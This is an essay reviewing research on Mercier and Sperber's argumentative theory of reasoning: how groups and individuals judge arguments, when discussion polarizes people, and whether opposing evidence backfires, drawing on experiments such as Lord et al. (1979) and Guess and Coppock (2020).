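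Children can often judge other people's arguments well too. In the last of their 2014 experiments, Trouche and colleagues gave 151 French ten-year-olds three tricky arithmetic problems. On two of them, groups nearly always got the right answer if one child already had it, even when another child was more confident. After discussing a problem with a classmate who had the right answer, children did about as well on a similar problem as those who had heard the experimenter explain the first one.

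Even younger children can tell a good reason from an empty one. Mercier et al. (2017) describe an experiment in which two people disagreed about which way someone had gone. One said she had seen him go that way, while the other gave the circular reason that he had gone that way because he went that way. Children between three and five tended to believe the first. Most such experiments involved middle-class Western children, whose parents talk to them a great deal. Castelain, Bernard and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of power and reason on young Maya children's endorsement*, found that children could also tell strong arguments from weak ones in a Maya population where parents seldom reason with their children and more often impose their authority.

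Mercier uses evidence of this sort in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* (2011) to answer the suggestion that people simply learn to reason through argument. The evidence makes that suggestion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people argue in every known society and a three-year-old has already heard a lot of reasons.

### Problems without a provable answer

Questions about gun laws or abortion are harder to settle by proof than the puzzle about Paul and Linda. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed problems on a scale, from those with an answer that people can prove to each other, as in logic and mathematics, to matters of judgement, such as whether a painting is beautiful. The easier it is to prove an answer, the fewer group members need to have it at the start for the group to adopt it. With a logic puzzle, one member may be enough, whereas on a matter of judgement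 the majority usually wins.

Even some problems with right answers are settled more like matters of judgement. On the third problem given to the French children, about a stamp collector's profits, 5 of the 13 groups that included a child with the right answer failed, and the most confident child often prevailed. In an older study, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it, probably because none of them understood the concepts it required. Trouche and colleagues conclude that a good argument wins only when listeners already have the ideas they need to follow it. This explanation is sensible, but it means their results don't apply to much of politics, since few voters can judge the statistics in a study of a handgun ban.

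Recent experiments from Argentina are less encouraging about discussion. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically from the premises. Groups averaged 6.07 correct answers and individuals 5.70, a much smaller gain than with the card task. Groups did worse than individuals on bad arguments with believable conclusions, spotting the flaw 50% of the time compared with 61%. One such argument was that no actresses are writers and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every writer were a famous woman. Everyone in the group believed the conclusion, so presumably nobody tried very hard to refute the argument.

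In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi tested 111 students on arguments about abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020. The students gave the right answer 67% of the time alone and 77% in groups. The groups' answers fitted majority rule better than a rule in which one correct member convinces the rest. The researchers speculate that students may have neglected the logic while trying to win each other over to their views on abortion.

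The contrast with neutral topics is less certain than it looks. When only one member began with the right answer, groups discussing abortion got it right in 7 out of 17 cases (41%), compared with 27% for groups discussing arguments about neutral facts. Lone students who were right therefore did no worse on abortion, but on both topics they did badly compared with the Swiss students who solved the puzzle about Paul and Linda. One likely reason is that the Argentinian students had only two answers to choose from, so many of those who were right must have been guessing and had no good argument to offer. The sample was also lopsided, with 92% of the students on the pro-abortion side. A fairer test would put equal numbers of supporters and opponents in each group and check that those who were right knew why.

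### Do untrained people argue well?

Several critics think Mercier and Sperber overrate ordinary people's skill at argument. In a commentary on their 2011 article, the philosopher Maralee Harrell argues that people without training are generally poor at understanding, judging and producing arguments. In her own studies, college students could pick out the conclusion of a simple argument but were bad at identifying the premises and saying how they supported it. Other researchers found that people's views about who had the burden of proof depended on who had spoken first, and that people mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. Students improve when they take a course in argument. Since a college course matters to them, Harrell doubts that they do badly in experiments merely because nothing is at stake.

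The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that many people fail to offer real evidence when asked to justify their opinions. Similarly, in Wolfe's experiments, people wrote one-sided essays that readers found less convincing.

The theory predicts that people's opening arguments will be weak, so Kuhn's finding is not much of a problem for it. Trouche and colleagues cite that finding to support their claim that people are lazy when they produce arguments. Wolfe's finding is more of a problem. Harrell's point about premises seems to concern a different skill. You can see that a subway line being broken is a reason to avoid it without being able to label the parts of the argument, just as you can speak grammatically without knowing what a subordinate clause is.

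But some of her evidence is harder to dismiss. If people's judgement of a debate depends on who spoke first, they are not responding only to the quality of the arguments. She also cites studies in which people reasoned less well when they took part in an argument than when they watched one. The theory can explain this if participants are busy defending their side, but then ordinary arguments between two people are not quite the ideal setting for reasoning that Mercier and Sperber describe.

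Both sides agree that people can improve. *Natural born arguers*, a paper on education that takes a more favourable view of people's natural abilities, recommends exposing students to as many arguments against their own positions as possible. It also holds that teaching students the value of argument will help them reason alone as well. *Argumentative Reasoning* (2025), a review of how these skills develop, counts anticipating challenges to one's claims, which lazy reasoners don't do, as part of the mature skill.

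### Are listeners biased too?

The most direct challenge to the theory comes from experiments in which people judge arguments they dislike. Edwards and Smith (1996) asked people to judge arguments about controversial issues. People spent longer on the arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them, and rated them as weaker. Studies in which partisans read mixed evidence have found similar results. The participants appear to have been biased when they evaluated arguments, which the theory predicts they shouldn't be.

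Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were not really evaluating the arguments. Someone with an opinion to defend responds to an opposing argument by looking for counterarguments. This is a form of producing arguments, which is where the theory predicts bias. On this view, she rates the argument as weak because she has just thought of objections to it, and she never considered whether it might be right.

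The experiments with puzzles fit this explanation. Trouche and colleagues were surprised that confident people gave up their wrong answers so easily, because other studies had found that prior beliefs affect how people judge arguments. They suggest that the argument about Paul and Linda is so simple that people see its point before they start to think of objections. They add that this needs to be tested with other arguments and beliefs.

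In the abortion experiment, students working alone were also better at rejecting invalid arguments when they disliked the conclusion. By our calculation from Massolo and Traversi's figures, they accepted 23% of the invalid arguments for conclusions they disliked and 38% of those for conclusions they liked. They accepted valid arguments about equally often, at 65% when they disliked the conclusion and 66% when they liked it.

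According to a popular explanation of how people solve logic problems, they look for a way the argument could work if they find its conclusion believable, and for a way it could fail if they don't. Looking for objections does no harm in logic and catches mistakes, because a valid argument has no counterexample to find and an honest reasoner has to accept it. But political arguments are nearly always open to some objection. A gun-control supporter who looks for a flaw in an unwelcome study will find one, whether or not that study is better than the one she likes. The same habit can therefore help people judge logic puzzles but mislead them about policy.

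Time pressure might help separate judging an argument from arguing back. If the bias comes from counterarguments, it should shrink when people have no time to think of any. But Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that people solving logic problems with believable or unbelievable conclusions were more biased when they had to answer quickly. This counts against Mercier and Sperber's reply, though not decisively, because people in a hurry may have judged only whether the conclusion sounded true and skipped the argument.

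Mercier and Sperber also predict that distrusting a speaker will affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they understand it. A proof, for example, is just as convincing when it comes from someone dishonest. Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted greatly, and the source did not seem to affect their judgments. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how people judge arguments whose conclusions they dislike, which is what the dispute is about.

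A better experiment would have people judge arguments against their own political views while doing a distracting task, such as remembering a string of numbers. They would need enough time to follow each argument but too little attention left to think up objections. Neutral judges could rate the strength of the arguments beforehand, since there would be no right answer. If partisans still marked down strong arguments for the other side, their evaluation would itself be biased, and Mercier and Sperber would have to give up part of the theory. If the bias disappeared, Mercier and Sperber's reply would be right. Even then, partisans would still reach biased verdicts in ordinary life, where they are not distracted and do think of objections.

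## How does the theory explain why people grow more extreme?

Mercier uses the difference between producing arguments and judging them to predict when people will become more extreme.

### When Mercier expects polarization

He sorts the situations in which people reason by how much dialogue they involve and how much opinions conflict, whether between people or inside one person's head.

| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
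|---|---|---|
| **No dialogue** | You think alone about something on which you have a strong opinion. You find reasons for it and accept them even if they are weak. | You think alone while torn between two opinions. The one with the most readily available reasons wins. |
| **Arguments without dialogue** | You read an inconclusive argument against a strong opinion. You think of objections, and the argument either has no effect or backfires. | You read a strong argument against a strong opinion, or a decent argument against a weak one. You move towards its conclusion. |
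| **Dialogue** | You talk with people who agree with you. Arguments for the shared opinion pile up, nobody examines them closely, and the group may become more extreme. | You talk with people who disagree with you. Each side tests the other's arguments, and the best-defended opinion gains ground. |

People can become more extreme in all three situations in the left-hand column because they produce many more arguments than they evaluate. In the right-hand column, a person torn between two opinions also produces all her own arguments, but for both sides. She ends up with whatever is easiest to justify, like the people who chose the cockroach-shaped chocolate over the heart.

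Mercier uses "conflict" to mean how far an argument makes people doubt their own opinion. A supporter of gun control may disagree with every word of a feeble article against it and still have little conflict. The table will fit any result if we decide that an argument caused conflict only after seeing that it changed people's minds, so a fair test has to measure the strength of the argument, or of people's opinions, beforehand. Mercier cites some evidence of this kind. In experiments where an argument backfired with some participants, it often persuaded others, typically those who had been less opposed to its conclusion.

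### Thinking alone

In an experiment by Sadler and Tesser (1973), which Mercier and Sperber describe, people listened to a recording of someone who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Some then spent time thinking about this person, while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the person gave more extreme opinions, both positive and negative.

The psychologist Abraham Tesser and others found this "mere thought" effect repeatedly. It is stronger when people think for longer and are more motivated to think. It occurs only when people know enough about the subject, and it is much weaker when the thing they are judging is in front of them. In later experiments, participants wrote a short essay instead of just thinking, and the more arguments they wrote for one side, the further they moved towards it.

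Mercier and Sperber suggest that these people were thinking less about the person or object than about how to defend their first reaction. This would explain why knowledge matters, since people need it to make arguments. But nobody had challenged the participants or told them to expect a challenge. Someone who dislikes a voice on a recording may simply remember the remarks that fit her impression, without imagining anyone who would contradict her. The essays are closer to real arguments, but people who felt strongly from the start may have both written more one-sided essays and shifted their views further.

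Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. After answering, some participants had to give reasons for their answer, some had to give reasons against it, and a control group gave no reasons. Those who gave reasons for their answer were no more overconfident than the control group, but those who gave reasons against it were much less overconfident. Mercier and Sperber conclude that people look for supporting reasons without being asked, but look for opposing reasons only when asked.

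This is stronger evidence that one-sided thinking has an effect, but the effect is on confidence. Being too sure that the Sabines were Roman is different from moving from a mild opinion to a radical one. *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, a 2012 article by Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, treats overconfidence and polarization as two separate results of solitary reasoning.

If people reason to prepare for challenges, they should be more one-sided once they have told others what they think, because they now have a position to defend. In experiments, thinking about an issue does polarize people much more when they have committed to an opinion. People also strengthen their position when they know they will have to justify it, which psychologists call *bolstering*.

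Yet Mercier and Landemore also recommend accountability, or having to defend your opinion to an audience, as a way to get people who reason alone to consider other points of view. Both claims can be true if the timing matters. An audience gives people good reason to consider possible objections before they take a position, but to defend the position once they have announced it. Nora, the canvasser who read two studies of a handgun ban, was in the second, worse situation because she had been asking people to vote for stricter gun laws before she opened either study.

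The theory doesn't predict that solitary thought will always make people more extreme. People who look for reasons to support an opinion and find none good enough may give it up or retreat to a weaker one that is easier to defend. Mercier adds that people who have recently argued with someone remember the other side's points and reason in a more balanced way.

### Reading an opposing message

Reading the other side's arguments may not cure one-sided thinking. The reader doesn't have to come up with those arguments herself, but she can still come up with objections to them, and the author can't reply.

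Mercier returns to Sarah and Martin, who are choosing between apartments in Soho and Brooklyn, and imagines them arguing by text message. Martin writes that his commute would be shorter from Brooklyn. Sarah sends several objections, but Martin can't get to his phone. In a conversation, he would have answered some of them and she would have learned which were weak. Without his answers, she may become more convinced that she is right. Mercier thinks something similar happens when people read newspapers, watch television or take part in a psychology experiment. He again blames the objections people think of, not their first judgement of the argument.

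The death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues (1979) seems to fit this description. Participants read two studies with almost identical methods and consistently rated the one that contradicted their view as much worse. Nobody was there to point out that the other had the same faults.

Unanswered objections alone explain why opposing messages fail to persuade people, but not why they would make anyone more extreme. Objections to an argument should only cancel its effect. If Sarah thinks Martin's point about commuting is worthless, she has no more reason to prefer Soho than she had before he made it. To become more extreme, she must also think of new points in favour of Soho while answering him, or take the weakness of his argument as a sign that there are no better ones. Both seem likely enough, since a person arguing against Brooklyn will soon start listing the attractions of Soho,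 and we often judge a case by the best argument we have heard for it.

People who know more can think of more objections. Taber and Lodge (2006) found that political attitude polarization was easiest to observe in the most knowledgeable participants. Mercier takes this to show that the bad effects of reasoning do not come only from ignorance or a lack of skill. The finding also suggests that giving people more information about an issue may not bring their opinions closer together.

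Mercier's main evidence that the missing reply matters is that people change their minds more readily in discussion. Written messages in favour of flu vaccination are largely ineffective, while a discussion with experts increased support for vaccination significantly. But these results come from different studies, and an expert in the room may be more persuasive than a leaflet for many reasons besides her ability to reply. A better test would be to give people the same arguments from the same expert, and let only half of them raise objections and hear her answers. Researchers also disagree about how often opposing messages backfire.

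### Talking with people who agree

The theory's explanation of group polarization builds on older work by the psychologists Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein. According to their *persuasive arguments theory*, the direction a group moves depends on which arguments its members can think of and how strong those arguments are. If most of the available arguments favour one side, discussion spreads them and moves the group further towards that side. An argument everyone already knows has little effect because it gives nobody a new reason.

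Suppose five neighbours are discussing whether to close their high street to cars. There are six good arguments for doing so, and each neighbour knows two of them:

- Anna thinks it would prevent accidents and make the air cleaner.
- Ben thinks it would reduce noise and leave room for café tables.
- Carla thinks the buses would run faster and there would be space for a market.
- David thinks it would prevent accidents and reduce noise.
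- Ella thinks it would make the air cleaner and the buses faster.

All five also know the same argument against the plan, which is that customers who drive may shop elsewhere. If we count every argument equally, each neighbour starts with two arguments for and one against, a balance of +1. After they tell each other everything they know, each has six arguments for the plan and still one against, a balance of +5. They have all gone from mild to strong support, although nobody said anything false or irrelevant.

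The result depends on the five people knowing different arguments. If all five had started with the same two arguments for the plan, they would have learned nothing from each other and stayed at +1. Mercier and Landemore likewise say that people who share an opinion usually have partly different reasons for it.

Suppose five other neighbours have the opposite outlook, each knowing two of six arguments against the plan and one argument for it. If they meet without the first group, they go from −1 to −5, and the distance between the two groups grows from 2 to 10. But if all ten neighbours meet, and the one argument each group knew against its own view is among the other group's six, everyone ends up with six arguments on each side and a balance of zero.

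Real arguments vary in strength, and people forget some of what they hear. A careful listener might also allow for the fact that her friends all lean the same way. But the example shows that a group can become more extreme without anyone making an obvious mistake.

The argumentative theory isn't needed to explain the basic effect, because five perfectly impartial people who reported all they knew would also have gone from +1 to +5. Mercier and Sperber add an explanation of why the group doesn't correct itself. Because of the myside bias, members look for more reasons for the plan instead of asking what might be wrong with it. People also examine an argument less closely when they like its conclusion, so nobody checks whether the buses would run faster. In a group with mixed opinions, an opponent would look for problems with the plan and check the arguments for it.

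Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tried something like the example with real people. They brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups, some from Boulder, which is mainly liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is mainly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, civil unions for same-sex couples, and affirmative action, which means giving preference to members of disadvantaged groups. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. According to the earlier working paper by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), this significantly widened the division between the two cities, and opinions within each group became more alike.

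The Colorado result is what we would expect if the groups were pooling their arguments, since people who end up with the same list of reasons will tend to agree. But we would also expect it if people simply wanted to fit in. Social psychologists have long considered this possibility, which they call *social comparison*. On this view, people learn from the discussion what their group admires and adopt a slightly stronger version of it, whether or not they have heard a new argument. Isenberg (1986) reviewed the research and concluded that both processes contribute to group polarization and that arguments usually have the larger effect. The Colorado result therefore fits the argumentative theory but gives little reason to prefer it to social comparison. It also comes from a small experiment in two cities with unusually clear political leanings.

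### Is group polarization a law?

Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar who helped to run the Colorado experiment, had already called the effect a law in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) and a "statistical regularity" that scholars had largely neglected (Sunstein 2000). Mercier and Sperber object that this regularity holds only in artificial situations, where people debate a question although they already tend to agree on it. Mercier and Landemore add that Sunstein's own examples show equally well that discussion makes a group more extreme only if the group leans one way at the start. Robert Baron, who reviewed the research in 2005, called a like-minded group "the crucial antecedent condition" for group polarization.

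The theory predicts the opposite for groups whose members disagree. They should move closer together, because each side's bias limits the other's. Laboratory experiments by Kogan and Wallach (1966) and by Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) found this. Many groups in studies of political and legal discussions have not polarized either. If one side has much better arguments, the theory predicts that the whole group will move towards that side, even if that takes it far from the middle.

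Sunstein, who described group polarization as a "law", acknowledged that groups of citizens brought together by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarize. He put this down to the unusual setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue. The two camps disagree mainly about how often people discuss politics only with those who agree with them.

Mercier and Landemore think people have little reason to argue with someone who shares their opinion. In their view, like-minded groups usually argue because a psychologist tells them to or because a judge wants a well-supported verdict. This underestimates how often people exchange reasons without setting out to argue. The members of Nora's party branch trade points about gun laws because they enjoy it and because they want something to say to voters. Mercier and Landemore themselves cite a study by Hansen (2003)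 in which people received new information about a political issue. When they discussed it with family and friends, they learned more facts that supported their initial position. When they met people with other opinions at an organised weekend of discussion, they learned more facts that supported the opposing view. In this study, people's ordinary conversations were the one-sided ones.

Mercier and Landemore describe such settings as outside reasoning's *normal conditions*, a term they borrow from the philosopher Ruth Millikan for the circumstances to which an evolved device is adapted. Normal conditions in this sense need not be common today, or good. A theory about what reasoning evolved for could therefore still be true even if modern people mostly discuss politics with their allies, but we could then infer less from it about how rare group polarization is likely to be.

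Even firm allies may disagree about how to reach a shared goal. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber discuss twelve men, mostly Quakers, who campaigned against the British slave trade. All opposed slavery and could easily have talked each other into demanding the immediate freeing of every slave, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead, their meetings led them to concentrate on ending the trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest this happened because the men agreed about the goal but not about the best way to reach it, so their arguments still met with objections. This is a plausible reading of one case, and it implies that whether a group grows more extreme depends on whether its members disagree about the question they are discussing, not on whether they belong to the same party. Mercier also cites a study of like-minded groups by Grönlund and colleagues (2015) as a possible exception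 to the usual pattern, in which such groups grow more extreme.

### Could taking sides be useful in itself?

In the account so far, polarization is an unintended result of reasoning in the wrong setting. In a commentary on the 2011 article, the psychologist David Pietraszewski suggested that it might sometimes be the purpose of arguing. He agreed that people want the truth about some matters, such as which side of the river a bear is on. But people also use agreement and disagreement to show whom they support and to find out who will support them. If argument evolved partly to help people do this, he reasoned, they would confuse the quality of an argument with the identity of the person making it, and who is speaking would matter as much as what they say.

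Mercier and Sperber partly accepted this. They wrote that people can use arguments "not so much to convince but to polarize", and that polarization, which they had discussed mostly in negative terms, probably does serve a function of the kind Pietraszewski described. But they doubted that it was a function of *reasoning*. They attributed it to a wider set of social abilities that use arguments among other things, and they took the same position on displays of loyalty in 2019.

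This concession matters more than they seem to allow. If people become more extreme partly to show their loyalty, then some polarization has little to do with unexamined arguments, and including opponents in the discussion might make it worse by giving people someone to take sides against. The experiment with trusted and distrusted sources counts against Pietraszewski's prediction about who is speaking, though distrusting a stranger is not the same as belonging to a rival party.

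Researchers could test the two explanations against each other in a like-minded group whose members already know the same arguments. Discussion would give them no new arguments, so if it still made them more extreme, persuasive arguments could not be the reason. The researchers could then ask for everyone's opinion both aloud and in a secret ballot. If people took a more extreme position aloud than in the ballot, they would be displaying their loyalty, and we would have less reason to think the discussion had changed their beliefs.

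## How often do opposing arguments push people further apart?

Researchers call it *backfire* or *backlash* when an argument against someone's view leaves her surer of it. Mercier and Sperber relied on well-known experiments that seemed to show this effect, but other researchers have repeated some of those experiments and reached a different conclusion.

### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave a questionnaire to 151 Stanford students and picked out 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each of the 48 read two conflicting studies, both invented by the researchers. One compared neighbouring states and the other compared the same states before and after a change in the law, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

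For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the result. They then read about the method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. Finally, they rated the study and explained their rating in writing.

Participants rated how well two studies were conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

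After reading only the result cards, the students said they had moved with the evidence, even when it was unwelcome. Supporters reported becoming 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty after the card against deterrence, and opponents reported becoming 0.4 points more favourable after the card for it. Each side said the unwelcome study had strengthened its view only after the criticisms and the writing. This fits Mercier's view that the objections cause the backfire. But the pattern was less clear when other researchers repeated the experiment in 2014, because opponents said the unwelcome result alone had moved them 0.4 points further against the death penalty.

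### Asking people how much they have changed

Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their opinions had changed, rather than comparing their opinions before and after the experiment. A student who has just spent ten minutes finding fault with a study may well say that it made her more certain, even if she would answer a question about the death penalty the same way as before.

How researchers measure changes in opinion seems to matter a great deal. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*. People preferred essays that agreed with them and reported becoming more extreme on the death penalty, as in the 1979 experiment. But Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, list five groups that repeated that experiment, including Miller's, and point out that none of those that measured opinions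 before and after found polarization.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, suggest that researchers had been grouping together two kinds of change. Some people move from a moderate opinion to a more extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao regard as genuine polarization. Others move from no opinion to a moderate one. Kuhn and Lao found that the first kind was infrequent.

In a footnote to their 2011 article, Mercier and Sperber offered an explanation that they thought could account, at least in part, for these failures to find polarization. Polarization is most likely in people with very strong opinions, but those people are already at one end of the scale when the experiment starts. If someone rates their support for the death penalty 7 out of 7, the researchers cannot measure any increase.

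The explanation is reasonable for people at the very end of a scale, but it doesn't apply to anyone who still has room to move. And if polarization happens mainly to people whose opinions are already as extreme as the scale allows, before-and-after measures can give little evidence that it happens at all.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found polarization when they compared participants' opinions before and after reading arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action. Participants disputed the arguments they disliked, accepted the others without much criticism, and picked sources on their own side when they could choose what to read. Their opinions became stronger, especially if they had started with strong opinions or knew a lot about politics.

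This is better evidence than the students' own reports. But Taber and Lodge compared people's opinions with what the same people had thought earlier, not with the opinions of similar people who had read nothing. The "mere thought" experiments showed that people's opinions can become more extreme just from thinking about a subject. So the opinions Taber and Lodge measured could have hardened even without the opposing arguments.

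### Giving different people different evidence

The students in the 1979 experiment all read the same mixture of evidence, so there was nobody to compare them with. Guess and Coppock addressed this in three experiments by randomly assigning the evidence each person saw.

The first took place in June 2016, soon after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. A representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs linking strict gun laws to less gun crime, graphs linking them to more gun crime, or no graphs. In the second, 1,169 people recruited online watched two videos about the minimum wage, which were both in favour of raising it, both against, one of each, or both neutral. In the third, 686 people with clear views on the death penalty read two reports adapted from the 1979 experiment. Each report could present evidence that the death penalty deters crime, evidence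 that it does not, or inconclusive evidence, in any combination. The totals for the last two experiments come from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of corrections that leaves the conclusions unchanged.

The table compares people who saw only evidence for a policy with people who saw only evidence against it. Each figure is how much higher the first group's answers were, calculated from Guess and Coppock's estimates.

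| Question | People already in favour of the policy | People already against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the death penalty reduce crime? (1 to 7) | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Do you support the death penalty? (1 to 7) | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| What should the minimum wage be? | $3.10 | $1.30 |
| Should the government raise the minimum wage? (1 to 7) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Do you support stricter gun laws? (share saying yes) | 8 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

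All of these figures are positive, whereas some would be close to zero or negative if unwelcome evidence had regularly backfired. However, the opponents' figures for death penalty support and gun laws are small enough to be due to chance. Guess and Coppock also estimated the effects of favourable and unfavourable evidence separately, and 23 of the 24 effects went in the direction of the evidence. In the first experiment, evidence that gun control didn't work reduced support most reliably among people who supported it.

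The third experiment also tests the 1979 claim about mixed evidence. Opponents of the death penalty who read one report on each side believed more strongly that it deterred crime than those who read two inconclusive reports, by 0.30 points. Supporters moved the same way by 0.28 points, though this could be chance. If mixed evidence drove people apart, opponents should have believed in deterrence less.

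The minimum wage experiment also addresses Mercier and Sperber's footnote. People could name any hourly wage from nothing to $25. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who had watched one video on each side asked for about $12 on average, so they had plenty of room to go up. Those who watched two videos against an increase asked for $1.70 less. Opponents who had watched one video on each side asked for about $7, so they had room to go down. Two videos in favour of an increase led them to ask for about 60 cents more, though that estimate is less certain.

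Guess and Coppock also ran the same analysis that Lord and colleagues had used on their students, on the 118 people who had read one death penalty report on each side, and got much the same results. Each side preferred the report that agreed with it. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against. So the 1979 findings hold up very well, but it was a mistake to conclude that the evidence had made people more extreme.

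These experiments don't rule out backfire, because Guess and Coppock measured averages, which could hide a few people who moved away from the evidence among many who moved towards it. People who saw two of the minimum wage videos, one on each side, gave more spread-out answers than people who saw neutral videos. Some of them may have moved in opposite directions, or some may only have moved further than others in the same direction. Guess and Coppock cannot tell which.

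### Correcting false beliefs

Much of what people have heard about backfire comes from research on factual corrections. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) put corrections into mock news articles, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and found that some people believed the false claim more strongly after reading the correction. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter tried 36 versions of this experiment on different issues and found backfire in one. Porter and Wood later tested more than fifty corrections and found no backfire.

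The evidence of backfire is harder to dismiss for vaccines. In one experiment, people wary of vaccines said they were less likely to vaccinate after reading a correction of a false belief about vaccines. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) obtained a similar result with the flu vaccine. Mercier cites both studies as evidence of backfire. But both studies measured intentions, and a correction can make a belief more accurate while also reminding a nervous person of what she fears. This may be a real kind of backfire, but it isn't clear that counterarguments cause it.

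Mercier's theory predicts that weak arguments will backfire and strong ones will persuade. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for a similar pattern, in which people resist unwelcome information up to a point and then start to accept it. According to Guess and Coppock, small amounts of information in that study had effects too small to distinguish from zero, while large amounts moved people in the expected direction. Weak evidence seems to have done very little, an outcome Mercier also allows for.

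### Moving in the same direction

Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people on opposite sides usually respond to information by moving in the same direction by about the same amount, so the gap between them stays about the same. Reading a newspaper article or watching a video typically shifts views by about five percentage points, and about a third to a half of that effect remains ten days later.

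In one of his examples, some people read a *Wall Street Journal* article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator who wanted to replace the American income tax with a flat tax of 14.5%, and a comparison group didn't. Coppock and his colleagues then asked everyone how much they favoured a flat tax, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 points for Democrats. Among journalists, lawyers, political staff and other policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 points for Democrats, though the increase among these Democrats could be due to chance.

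On average, neither party moved away from the article's position, but "parallel" is a generous description of the changes. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both groups, so the article left the parties further apart. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a written discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one side moves two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning has held one side back.

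Others in the discussion thought that Coppock had disproved backfire but not motivated reasoning. Andrew Little, who builds mathematical models of motivated reasoning, argued that it usually weakens the effect of unwelcome information and seldom reverses that effect. A partisan who gives an opposing argument half the weight it deserves is biased, but she will still move towards it. Coppock's experiments would show her moving in the right direction, but they have no agreed standard for how far she should have moved. Coppock accepts that the experiments alone could not show whether her updating was rational.

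Coppock also leaves out messages about which party supports what, and these can push people in opposite directions. When Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican voters tend to like it more and Democrats to like it less. Eunji Kim pointed out in the same discussion that most political messages now contain such cues. So a real campaign could still drive voters apart, though its arguments might not be the cause.

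People can also come to dislike each other while persuading each other a little. Coppock imagines an uncle who argues for a border wall at a family dinner. His niece ends up liking the wall slightly less, because she associates it with people like him, and liking her uncle much less. But she is a bit more willing to spend money on other kinds of border security, since he mentioned some threats she hadn't thought about. If you asked her about the conversation, she would probably say that he had made her more certain he was wrong. Something similar may have happened to the Stanford students, who had to say how their views had changed.

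### Are better reasoners more biased?

According to Mercier, the best reasoners, and not only the best informed, are sometimes the most biased. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), in which Dan Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a small table of numbers.

In one version, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of those who used the cream improved, compared with about 84% of those who didn't, so the patients did better without it. Most people say the cream helped because they see that 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to answer correctly.

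In another version, the same kind of table showed whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more crime or less. Being good with numbers now helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, doing the harder calculation when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

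The theory of motivated numeracy fits well with Mercier's picture of reasoning as a tool for defending opinions. But a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm that the most numerate people were the most biased. Coppock's experiments also offer indirect evidence against the theory. Better-educated and less-educated people changed their opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount in response to information, though he did not test numeracy directly.

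Mercier's theory does not depend on motivated numeracy. It predicts that skill won't make people look for objections to their own views, but it doesn't require skilled people to be more one-sided than others. Taber and Lodge's finding about knowledgeable people is still some evidence that skilled people are more one-sided, but, as mentioned, their study has the problem that everyone in it read the arguments.

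Even a reliable gap between the parties would not show that people were reasoning towards the answer they wanted. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this objection in a 2020 article on research into politically motivated reasoning. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true. If your bathroom scales show that you lost ten kilos overnight, you will suspect the scales, however much you want to be thinner. Similarly, a liberal who has long believed that handgun bans work may closely examine a table that suggests otherwise simply because it surprises her. Randomly assigning people to read welcome or unwelcome tables does not remove this problem, because the unwelcome tables are also the surprising ones.

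Kahan's participants had to say what the table showed, not whether a ban would work, so their earlier beliefs should not have affected their answers. But those beliefs could still have affected how carefully they checked the numbers. To show that motives matter, researchers would have to change what people want to be true without changing what they already believe, which is difficult with something like party loyalty.

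### What remains of Mercier's account

The bias in how people criticise arguments has persisted. In 2014, people still rated the study they agreed with as better, by about as much as the Stanford students had in the 1970s. Mercier and Sperber's theory was meant to explain this bias, which has been very easy to reproduce.

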